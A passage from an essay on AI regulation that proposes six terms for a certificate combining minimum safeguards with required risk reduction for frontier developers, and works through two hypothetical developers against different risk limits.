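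By Parekh's account, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so costs are less of a worry than they would be if the rules covered every small business that adapts a model. Liability is a weaker answer for catastrophes, because a court can't collect more than a company owns, and it can't collect anything until the harm has happened. Amodei wants both rules and liability. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, he says that complying with AI law should not protect a company from being sued.

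Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was already winning the race it proposed to slow. This is a good objection to Anthropic's voluntary 14 days, but a weaker one to the November plan, which would let outsiders block a model, as long as Congress doesn't let the companies set the thresholds.

### Terms for a combined certificate

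A certificate that required both a minimum level and improvement could have six terms.

1. **Minimum safeguards.** The regulator lists the safeguards that each dangerous capability requires and the test that each must pass. The list covers models in training, in testing and in use by the developer's own staff. A developer that fails one item gets no certificate, however fast it is improving.
2. **A stated risk limit.** The certificate prints the highest yearly chance of catastrophe that the regulator will accept. The developer has to argue that it is below the limit, and an auditor it did not choose has to find the argument convincing after allowing for uncertainty. Weaker safeguards at a rival company don't raise the limit.
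3. **An improvement schedule with an end date.** Below the limit, the developer agrees to further reductions over, say, three years. The regulator fixes the whole schedule in advance, so a developer that finishes early doesn't receive a harder one until the end date. By then, the developer must have made the reductions or shown that the missing ones were not reasonably practicable.
4. **Expiry on each major capability gain.** The certificate lapses when a model crosses a named capability threshold or is significantly more capable than the one the auditors examined. The developer may not use the new model to build its successor until it has a new certificate. Amodei's 60 to 90 days could serve as the minimum time for the audit.
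5. **No credit across hazards.** Biological weapons, cyberattacks, theft of the model and loss of control each have their own limit, and the separate limits add up to no more than the total. Excellent filters can't make up for weak security.
6. **Withdrawal.** The regulator suspends the certificate at once if a minimum safeguard fails or new evidence puts the risk above the limit. A missed improvement brings a warning, then a fine, and withdrawal if the developer still does nothing.

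The regulator treats a missed improvement more leniently because the developer's risk is still below the limit, and driving its customers to a more dangerous competitor would do harm. It would be a mistake to treat a failed safeguard as leniently.

The risk limit is the weakest term, because auditors can't yet verify small probabilities. Combining it with required safeguards is still better than using either alone, though both are crude. Auditors can test the safeguards, and the developer has to explain why they are enough to meet the numerical limit. If a developer can't credibly estimate the risk from a hazard, the regulator should treat that hazard as above the limit. This may well mean that no frontier developer would qualify today for its most capable models.

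A voluntary certificate that no developer can get would change very little. Until developers can qualify, the regulator could issue a narrower document listing which safeguards passed which tests on what date. The document would be useful to customers and insurers, but its title should not include the word "safe".

### A and B under the combined certificate

The result for Developers A and B depends on the limit. The table uses the 1% limit from the start of the comparison and HSE's figure for accidents that kill 50 or more people. It assumes that both developers have all the minimum safeguards.

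| Risk limit | Developer A (10%, halving every year) | Developer B (0.1%, not improving) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | Refused for about 3.3 years | Certified, with a duty to improve |
| 0.02% a year | Refused for about 9 years | Refused until it cuts its risk to a fifth |

Improving faster lets developer A reach the minimum level sooner, but A can't get a certificate before then. If the certificate is voluntary, A can keep operating in the meantime and has about a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe before its risk falls below 1%. The certificate protects the public from A only if the law forbids A to operate without one.

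However, A could lower its risk without waiting for its safeguards to improve. If the risk is proportional to use, serving a tenth as many users would immediately cut it to 1%. That wouldn't help much against theft or loss of control. To reduce those risks, A might have to stop training a model or put it in secure storage.

B gets its certificate because its 0.1% risk is under the 1% limit, but it must still adopt any reasonable measure that would lower that risk. If a new filter would halve B's risk at a modest cost, B has to install it by the end date. If B has already adopted every reasonable measure, it can keep the certificate without improving, which a pure trajectory certificate would not allow.

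B's certificate also lapses when B trains a much more capable model. If the certifier is only 90% sure that the new model is no worse than the old one, B fails on the worst-case figure of 10.1% calculated earlier. If the new model can be at most ten times as dangerous as the old one, the figure falls to 0.19%, and B would pass under the 1% limit but fail under HSE's.
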